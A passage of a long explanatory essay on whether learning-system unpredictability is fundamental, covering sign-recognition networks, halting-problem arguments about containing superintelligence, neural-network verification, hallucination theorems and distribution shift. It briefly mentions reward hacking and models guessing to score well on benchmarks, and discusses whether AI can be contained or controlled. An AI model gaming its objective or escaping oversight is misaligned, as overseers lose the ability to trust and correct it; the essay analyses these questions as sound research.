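# Is the unpredictability of learning systems fundamental or an engineering problem, and what does the answer mean for human oversight?

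## What does it mean to call a learning system unpredictable?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Most learning systems today are neural networks. People use them to steer cars and read medical scans, and they sometimes fail in ways that surprise the people who built them. Researchers disagree about why. Some hold that such surprises are inherent in learning, so no future method will eliminate them all. Others think the methods are still immature, and that better design can remove the failures or make them acceptably rare. The answer matters for human oversight because unforeseeable failures are a reason to have a person who can step in before they cause harm, but they also make it less clear what that person could usefully do.

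Part of the disagreement is about words, since "unpredictable" and "fundamental" each have several meanings. A simple example, a network that reads road signs from camera images, is enough to show how these meanings differ.

### How a network comes to read signs

The earliest programs for reading traffic signs followed rules based on features that engineers chose by hand, such as colour, shape and edges. According to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), these programs needed manual tuning and worked poorly when lighting or viewpoint changed.

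A neural network has no such rules. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. Each unit in the network takes some numbers x, multiplies them by its own weights w, adds a constant b and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The results go to the next layer of units, and so on until the last layer, which gives one score for each type of sign. The weights and constants are the parameters. ResNet50, a standard image network that Zhao and colleagues tested, has 25.6 million of them.

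Training sets their values. A well-documented case, by now a historical one, comes from Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They began with small random weights, between −0.05 and 0.05, and a set of 26,640 labelled photographs of German road signs. The training program runs a photograph through the network and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves the weight a little that way:

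w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for each photograph, many times over. Cireşan and colleagues trained 25 networks this way, which took 37 hours on four graphics cards, and averaged their answers. On 12,569 photographs not used in training, the combined system made 68 errors, a rate of 0.54%, which was about half as many as people made.

The engineers chose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but no one specified what a speed-limit sign is. People have to find out after training what the weights encode about signs.

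### Four kinds of unpredictability

In the simplest kind of unpredictability, the same question can get different answers. A trained network with fixed weights, like the one from 2012, gives in effect the same output for the same image every time. Answers can vary when the software draws random numbers as it runs. Systems built on language models usually do this, choosing each next word at random but favoring the more likely ones. *SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sign reader of this type. One model describes the sign in words, a database returns the five closest official designs, and a language model picks one. Five runs on the same collection of real signs from Ohio roads gave accuracies between 80.56% and 84.27%. The percentages imply 145 to 151 correct readings per run, with a few signs dropping out of some runs. The totals hardly changed, but they do not show how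 many individual signs were read differently from one run to the next. Results can also vary by chance when developers train a system again from scratch. On handwritten digits, five of the 2012 networks with the same design and the same preparation of the images had error rates from 0.29% to 0.50%. Developers can suppress much of the variation between runs by always taking the most likely word. This kind of unpredictability belongs to reliability, which means how consistently a system does its job under stated conditions, as distinct from its average accuracy.

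Failure on unfamiliar inputs is harder to deal with. Researchers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and they call a system robust if its performance holds up when inputs or conditions change. Zhao and colleagues retrained their sign readers with all signs from one region left out and then tested them on that region. ResNet50 had scored 92.6% on an ordinary test. Across ten left-out collections it averaged 89.0%, and on Polish signs it fell to 84.6%. CLIP, a network first trained on pictures paired with captions, went from 95.3% to 93.5% and scored 97.2% on the Polish signs. The test sets differ, so these are not strict before-and-after figures, but the size of the gap plainly depends on the model as well as on the signs. German signs make a telling comparison. None of the 19 models that Zhao and colleagues trained without them got more than 95.0% right on the collection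 that Cireşan's group had used, where the 2012 system, trained on German signs, reached 99.5%. (The newer models had 454 types to choose from and the old one 43, which accounts for some of the difference.)

A system can also flag what it does not recognise. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) shows an in-vehicle sign reader, trained on 41 types of sign, labelling a direction board of a type outside its training "unknown" with 91% confidence. Engineers want this behaviour, but a single picture cannot show how often it happens. The worst case for robustness is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong.

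A sign reader may also be opaque, meaning that nobody can explain why it gave a particular answer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in 2016: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A carmaker may refuse to publish its network, a driver may lack the training to understand it, and an engineer who can see every weight may still be unable to say why it read a 20 as a 70. Publication and education would remove the first two sources, so the argument over fundamental limits concerns the third. Doboszewski and Elder note that one can still ask two different questions there, why these weights turned this image into that answer and why training produced these weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside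 it, mostly addresses the first question.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the strongest form of opacity its usual definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for judging the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He had computer simulations in mind, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow, and he later extended the idea to neural networks.

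Essential opacity is defined relative to a knower, so a process can be essentially opaque to humans and transparent to something else. Humphreys also grants that if new mathematics supplied direct solutions to the equations behind a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Essential opacity, as he uses the term, therefore does not prove that no future method can help. It also depends on which elements of the process count as relevant. Someone who only wants to know how often the sign reader errs does not need to know most of the multiplications. Doboszewski and Elder argue on similar grounds that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check the results. For example, a car might compare its reading with a map of speed limits.

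Finally, training can leave a system with traits that its developers did not foresee. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists several from the wider field, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing the intended task, and capabilities that appear unexpectedly in language models. A result from sign recognition may be another example. CLIP labels a picture by finding the category text that fits it best. Zhao and colleagues added true statements to those texts about where each sign stands and what rule it imposes. Before CLIP was trained on signs, the extra text raised accuracy from 6.6% to 9.7%. After CLIP was trained on sign names alone, the same text cut accuracy from 95.5% to 67.4%. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether this surprised them, but few people would expect accurate information to lower accuracy so much. When they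 included the descriptions in training, accuracy returned to 95.8%.

### One answer or a failure rate

We can try to predict what a system will do with the next sign, or only how often it will go wrong over many signs. The failure rate is much easier to estimate. The 2012 system made 68 errors in 12,569 trials. A standard statistical calculation puts its long-run error rate at roughly 0.4% to 0.7%, provided that the test photographs are a fair, independent sample of the signs a car will meet. That condition fails in an unfamiliar country. The rate also doesn't indicate which signs the system will get wrong.

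An error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes networks that frequently misread a 20 speed limit as a 70, and others that confuse a school crossing with a cycle crossing. Each mistake counts as one error, but the first may make a car speed up where it should drive slowly, while the second still gives the driver a warning.

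Predicting where failures will cluster is a useful middle ground between predicting a single answer and predicting the overall failure rate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5% of the time on average. One car's success depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on how thick the fog is, and two cars follow no simple pattern. The owner of a car with a simple pattern can choose journeys that suit it. Engineers do the same when they restrict a system to an operating domain, the stated conditions in which they designed it to work and a regulator or maker has approved it. The paper concludes that predicting whether an output will be correct or safe is often more valuable than predicting the output itself, because people frequently use AI to get results they could not have produced.

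A network's own confidence score can serve as such a forecast. When Cireşan and colleagues set aside the 1% of photographs on which their system was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 0.54% to 0.24%. When they set aside 6.67%, about 840 photographs, only one error remained. They seem to have chosen these thresholds using the test photographs, so the error rate might be somewhat higher on new ones, and all the photographs came from the familiar German collection. Still, the result required only that the errors be concentrated among the low scores, and nobody had to explain the network's weights. Calibration is a stricter property, in which stated confidence agrees with how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers a calibrated system gives with 90% confidence are correct.

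A human supervisor's needs depend on how the oversight is arranged. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, as when the driver confirms each new speed limit before the car adopts it. With a human on the loop, the car changes speed by itself while the driver watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the car acts and nobody can stop it. A low failure rate may justify taking the person out. The rate alone is of little help to a person who stays, because they have to judge whether the car has read the current sign correctly. The 2012 thresholds suggest a mixed arrangement, in which the car handles the confident readings and passes about one in fifteen to the driver.

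However, being in the loop does not guarantee control. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, points out that a person can be in the loop without understanding the system or being able to influence it. He adapts two further conditions from the debate on autonomous weapons to science. The system's behaviour must respond to the standards that the people in charge accept, and at least some of those people must be able to trace how it reaches its results. Ratti treats both conditions as matters of degree. He thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about neural networks, because scientists keep control over parts of the work that the network's opacity does not affect.

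### What "fundamental" can mean

A fundamental limit is one that no future method can remove, either for all systems or for a stated class of them. People use the word "fundamental" more loosely, to describe three different claims.

The strongest claim is that predicting any system is mathematically impossible. Similar theorems exist for computer programs, but it takes care to establish which systems they cover. A fixed sign reader performs a set number of operations and stops, so anyone with a copy can at least predict its answer to a particular image by running the copy.

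A different claim is that some error is unavoidable when learning from finite data. The right answers are known for the 26,640 German photographs. Countless settings of the weights agree on those images but disagree on others, and the photographs alone are not enough to determine which setting is right about a Polish sign. Developers have to assume that new inputs resemble old ones in some respect. More data reduces the disagreement but cannot eliminate it as long as the world can produce something the data did not cover. This seems to be the most plausible sense in which a sign reader's failures are fundamental, but it does not establish how frequent they must be, which is usually what a regulator wants to know.

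The weakest claim is that prediction takes too much time and computation in practice. The 2012 networks took images of 48 by 48 points in three colours. At 256 levels of brightness per colour, the number of possible images is finite but has more than 16,600 digits, so nobody will ever test them all. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly judges that full verification is no longer a feasible aim for many present systems, especially general-purpose ones. These practical limits can change. Cireşan and colleagues could train deep networks in 2012 partly because computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s. Better methods can also remove the need to test every input. Formal verification, for example, can prove mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set.

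The best-known positions in the dispute differ in which of these claims they rest on. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that unpredictability is inherent in sufficiently advanced AI, and his is the only one of these positions that needs a theorem to support it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the narrower claim that today's systems are not reliable enough for certain uses. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes that have to be explained afterwards. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want proofs that a powerful system meets its safety requirements before anyone relies on it. Amodei's claim could be true whether unpredictability is fundamental or an engineering problem,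 since either could make a system too unreliable for a job this year.

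## Do impossibility theorems show that its behaviour cannot be predicted?

Yampolskiy's position needs a theorem, and the usual candidates descend from work of 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that some questions about computation have no general method of solution. Turing's version leads to what is now called the halting problem. The problem is to find a checking program H that takes any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly determines whether P will ever stop when run on x.

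No such H can exist. If it did, someone could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and runs H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H fails on at least one program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and the same technique reappears below in a dispute about language models.

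Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. Take a property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing a certain password. No checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. (Questions about the text of a program, such as how long it is, are easy to settle.)

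*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a finite run is enough to prove that a program halts, but no method can certify in every case that a program never halts. Similarly, one harmful run proves that a program can do harm, but no number of harmless runs establishes what it will do next.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R will harm people given the state of the world D.

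To show that this function cannot exist, they describe a program that first runs an arbitrary program T, sealed off from the outside world, on an input I, and then carries out a harmful action. It reaches the harmful action only if T halts. Anyone who could decide whether the combined program does harm could therefore decide whether T halts, for every T and I, and Turing proved that nobody can.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must handle all programs. To apply it to a particular machine, Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input. Engineers can instead restrict themselves to programs they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate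 change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. They may be right, but no theorem supports this judgement about what useful machines require.

The theorem's definition of containment is also very strict, because the controller has to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not apply to a controller that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, but such a controller will block some harmless programs, perhaps a great many.

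Undecidability also does not make every individual program unpredictable. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them. When they wrote, the record holder with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 other five-state machines never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. The general problem remains undecidable, and the six-state case is still open.

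Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than 40 such results and marked which ones have proofs. Some of the results are weaker than their names suggest. They list the uncontainability theorem as proven, the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions", and the unexplainability of AI as unproven. They add that the uncontrollability proof would apply equally to controlling a human being, or even oneself. They conclude that nobody can ever have a 100% guarantee of safety, partly because of the limits of deduction and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. But they also conclude that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and a failure rate is one such guarantee.

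They also consider a human in the loop necessary for a safe system, by which they mean that the system stays receptive to information from people. Their reason is that human preferences keep changing and a machine cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. Undecidability would be a poor reason to include a person, because if human reasoning is computable, as the survey assumes of intelligent behaviour in general, a human checker can't solve the halting problem either.

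### A network that anyone could check, given enough time

These theorems do not apply to the road-sign network from the previous section. It always stops and can receive only finitely many images, so any exact question about it is decidable, such as whether it reads a 20 as a 70 in any image from a stated set, but the answer may take too long to compute.

Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, allow a better method than checking images one at a time, which is infeasible. The curve σ is max(0, z), so each unit is either inactive and outputs zero, or active and outputs its sum unchanged. Once we fix which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. A checker could then go through every pattern of active and inactive units. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer that tested a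 billion billion patterns a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to test that many.

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. One run of the network can confirm that a given input breaks a property, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an input, or rules one out, in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) established a matching hardness result even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

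These results describe the worst case. Many patterns of active and inactive units never occur for any real input, and a good algorithm can rule out large groups of them at once. *Reluplex* presents an algorithm that considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, and uses it to prove several properties of 300-unit networks intended for use on board aircraft. So this limit is real, but unlike Turing's, it can be pushed back with better algorithms.

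Language models are harder to classify. A single reply is finite text produced from finite text, so questions about it are decidable in principle. A model that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the general machine that Alfonseca and colleagues had in mind. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which studies whether a checker can decide if a language model's outputs obey a policy, accordingly treats bounded outputs and restricted programs as separate qualifications to its theorems. Any physical computer also has finite memory and so finitely many states, which makes its halting decidable. But n bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, so this decidability is of little practical use.

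Verification also faces a more mundane obstacle, because it needs a mathematical definition of the property being checked, and no one has written one for "does not harm people".

### Predicting a more capable agent

The main proof in Yampolskiy (2019), *Unpredictability of AI*, is by contradiction and does not use the halting problem. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot precisely and consistently foresee which actions it will take, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

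The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. Someone with a copy of the program could run it slowly and read off what it will do, without being clever. Yampolskiy could answer that the computer would then be doing the predicting, but in that case his result would apply only to unaided minds, and engineers use computers. The proof also rules out, at most, predicting every decision. A club chess player can often tell that a world champion is about to recapture a queen. Brcic and Yampolskiy later conceded much of this. They noted that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not exclude predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they asked how much predictability would be sufficient.

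Chess shows what can survive when exact prediction fails. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make each turn, as Yampolskiy points out. They could predict that it would try to win. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on the outcome. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

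E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player can predict the result more easily, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict.

Chess is an easy case, however, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning and no move can injure anyone away from the board. Yampolskiy argues that most routes to a desirable state of the world are undesirable or unsafe, and that people often cannot state the goal precisely. So even if we know that a system will reach its goal, we know little about what it will do on the way. This seems a better argument than his proof, and it applies to systems well short of superintelligence. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to limit what the system can do, as the rules of chess limit a player's moves.

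He also cites computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. Engineers can run an AI system in a simulation before they release it, but they learn only how it responds to the situations they thought to include. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that some irreducible processes become predictable on a larger scale, once the description leaves out the small details.

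### Is hallucination inevitable?

Researchers have debated impossibility most thoroughly for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which the model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong.

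*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. It uses a simplified "formal world" in which every question s has exactly one correct answer f(s). A model is any program that always returns an answer, and training takes it through a series of states as it sees more examples. The model hallucinates if every state gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

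Their proof is Turing's trick again. List all the states of all the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the diagonal:

f(sᵢ) = some answer other than hᵢ(sᵢ)

State h₀ is wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and so on. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the states from h₀ to hᵢ, each state hⱼ is wrong about sⱼ and every later question, so it is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument works for any architecture, any training method and any amount of data.

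The proof achieves its generality by fixing the models first and then constructing a world in which they err. This shows that every model errs in some world, but it gives no reason to think that ours is such a world. Xu and colleagues apply the result to reality by saying that the formal world is part of the real one, but the particular f in their proof is constructed only to differ from the models' outputs. They do list real problems that are too hard for any model with limited running time, such as printing every string of a given length, but failing at these is rather different from making a factual error such as inventing someone's birthday.

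A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still make errors so rarely that its users hardly notice, as long as people almost never ask those questions. Suzuki and colleagues make this point in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which gives no error rate. If a person's answers are computable, the same construction produces a world in which the human supervisor is wrong infinitely often too.

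Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, ask instead how often a model must err. They start with the base model, the product of the first stage of training, in which a network learns to imitate a large body of text. They divide the plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then consider an easier task, telling valid statements from errors in an even mixture of training text and randomly chosen errors. Any base model can do this job after a fashion: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. If err is the probability that the model generates an error and errᵢᵢᵥ ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies, then

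err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each person. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's output passes the 1/|E| threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof is short. Call the set of accepted statements A, and write p for probabilities in the training text. The classifier goes wrong on errors inside A and on valid statements outside it, so

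2 · errᵢᵢᵥ = |E ∩ A|/|E| + p(V \ A)

Each error in A has a probability above 1/|E| in the model, so |E ∩ A|/|E| is at most the chance that the model produces one of them. The share of training text outside A, p(V \ A), is at most δ greater than the share of the model's output outside A. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that share of the output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest is errors. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

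So a model that misclassifies 10% of statements must generate errors about 20% of the time, less the two corrections. Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete rule for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and δ from this bound. The corrections other than δ total about two percentage points with 100 million examples and about twelve with one million, so the bound is strong only when there is a lot of data.

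It also needs δ to be small. Standard training tends to make it small, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the loss. But a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ, since ordinary text rarely reads like that. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their simple counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and a calculator to answer what it can, and otherwise says "I don't know".

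They blame later training for the fact that finished models still hallucinate. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

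q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and guessing no longer pays. This part of their account treats hallucination as a problem of incentives that developers could change. The peer-reviewed version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, moved it into the title.

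The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues also grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they say that their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain.

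Theorists have since studied what a system loses by abstaining. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by never answering, and that the real trade-off is between abstaining and guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. The same trade-off applies to the overcautious controller of superintelligence. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the achievable error rate depends greatly on what a system has to learn. In its abstract setting, an algorithm receives endless examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. For any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors, but for certain larger collections no algorithm can achieve an error rate below 100%.

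*Innovation*, another 2026 reply, questions what counts as a hallucination. The 2025 work builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source documents can contain. *Innovation* points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 inequality avoids this problem by letting E contain only falsehoods.

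*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining when unsure, using simulated data matched to a published calibration curve. Cutting the hallucination rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers, or 39 of the 75 the model would have given on 100 questions. Its confidence scores were well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. The 2012 sign reader's scores separated them much better, since nearly all its errors had low confidence scores.

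## Can failure on unfamiliar inputs be designed away?

The 2012 sign reader's confidence scores did well on photographs from the same German collection as its training data. Mathematical guarantees about learning usually rest on a similar assumption, that training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, meaning a fixed set of possibilities with a fixed probability for each.

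A test then works like an opinion poll. If the n test images are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For the 12,569 German test photographs, the formula puts the measured rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% probability. The narrower range of 0.4% to 0.7% comes from a calculation that also uses the rarity of the errors. The formula can be applied without knowing anything about road signs or the network's weights, but its guarantee, like a poll's, covers only the population sampled.

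### What carries over to a new country

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a developer can still guarantee when the distribution changes. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For a classifier that chooses between two answers, their bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d is based on how often two classifiers that training could have produced disagree with each other. Each pair may disagree more often on the source than on the target, or the reverse, and the largest such difference across all pairs is ½d. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest total of source error and target error that any one of these classifiers achieves.

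Suppose a sign reader gets 2% of German signs wrong, ½d is 15% and λ is 1%. Its error rate on Polish signs is then at most 18%. Suppose the best joint classifier is wrong on 0.4% of German signs and 0.6% of Polish ones. Wherever the two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.4% of German signs. Their disagreement rate can be at most 15 points higher on Polish signs, or 17.4%. Adding the joint classifier's 0.6% error rate on Polish signs gives the limit of 18%.

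Developers can estimate d without knowing what any Polish sign means. They train a second classifier, of a suitable type, to tell German photographs from Polish ones, then add the share of German photographs it gets wrong to the share of Polish ones it gets wrong. Subtracting this total from 1 gives ½d. If ½d is 15%, the second classifier is wrong about 42.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. If it were wrong on only 10% of each country's photographs, ½d would be 80% and the ceiling would rise to 83%, too high to be useful. Photographs from two countries often differ in scenery and camera, so a good network may well tell them apart that easily.

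The full theorem also adds a term for the error in estimating d from a limited sample, and this term grows with the complexity of the classifier. If we take the number of parameters as a rough measure of complexity, a network the size of ResNet50 would need about 20 billion photographs from each country before this term alone fell below 100%. Nobody can measure λ without labelled Polish signs, so Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that it is small.

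So the bound specifies what a guarantee would require, but not how often a network will fail. It is compatible with both ResNet50's and CLIP's results on the Polish signs that Zhao and colleagues left out of training, even though ResNet50's error rate was more than five times CLIP's.

### What the data cannot settle

David Wolpert published the best-known form of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. The theorem makes no assumptions about how new inputs relate to old ones. If some images in a set are labelled for training and there are two possible labels, exactly half of all the possible ways to label the rest call any given unseen image a "20". Averaged over all these labellings, every learning method therefore gets half of the unseen images right, the same as guessing by coin flip.

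The theorem rules out a method that beats guessing in every possible world. However, the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and in most of them two almost identical pictures have unrelated labels. Road signs are different because people design signs with the same meaning to look alike. The theorem shows that learning needs assumptions, but it gives no reason to think those engineers make are false.

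Impossibility results for domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a learned rule from one distribution to another, are closer to practice because they allow the learner some assumptions. They show that neither a small λ nor a small d is enough by itself. For example, suppose two rules agree on every German sign and disagree on every Polish one. Whichever rule is true makes no errors in either country, so λ is zero. But the learner can't determine which one is true from German labels, even with unlimited unlabelled photographs from Poland.

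A hypothetical learner that can only use a brightness cut-off shows the opposite case. German signs all mean 20, Polish signs all mean 30, and the two alternate along the brightness scale. No cut-off separates the two countries' signs, so d is close to zero. Yet a learner that always answers "20" is always right in Germany and always wrong in Poland.

The obvious remedy is to label some Polish signs. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors in both countries. If Poland gets half the weight, the shift can make this average differ from the true Polish error by at most 8 points in the example above, instead of 16. Weighting Poland more heavily also adds statistical noise, because the Polish sample is small. Labelling local signs works well for a country the developer knows about in advance.

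Even within one country, more than one rule can fit the data. A network might recognise a 20 sign by its digits, or partly by the houses that tend to stand behind such signs, and both rules could score equally well on the German test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in deployment. Which network the developer gets may then depend on chance details such as the random starting weights.

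The earlier arithmetic shows how much such networks can disagree. Two sign readers that each get 2% of German signs wrong disagree on at most 4% of them. With ½d at 15%, they could disagree on as many as 19% of Polish signs, and nothing in the German test would indicate which one to trust.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public collection and ranking of image networks. It reports results for two networks that classified 87.0% and 85.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 38.8% and 22.0% of pictures with heavy artificial fog. The networks were trained with different methods, so this is not a pure case of underspecification, but nobody could have guessed the gap in fog from the scores on ordinary pictures. Developers can run a fog test before release and pick the network that does best, but only if they think of fog beforehand.

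### Recognising the unfamiliar

A system does not have to read an unfamiliar sign correctly if it can recognise that the sign is unfamiliar and pass it to a person. This is harder than it sounds, because the detector trains only on familiar inputs and has to recognise a category of which it has seen no examples.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs. A detector learns, in their sense, if its expected error approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated collection. If the collection contains all pairs, no detector can learn, because the two distributions may overlap and the same picture may come from either. Even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection if and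 only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but so many are possible that the result offers little practical reassurance.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more hopeful conclusions by separating two questions. One is whether a detector eventually succeeds if it keeps collecting examples. The other is whether a developer can know in advance how many examples will be enough. The answers depend on what we assume about the inputs:

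| Assumption | Does the detector eventually succeed? | Is the number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of fixed minimum size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the probabilities of one group vary smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of limited size |
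| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs form a region without holes or dents | Not in general, for inputs with two or more measurements | No |
| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes | Not in general, even in a region of limited size |

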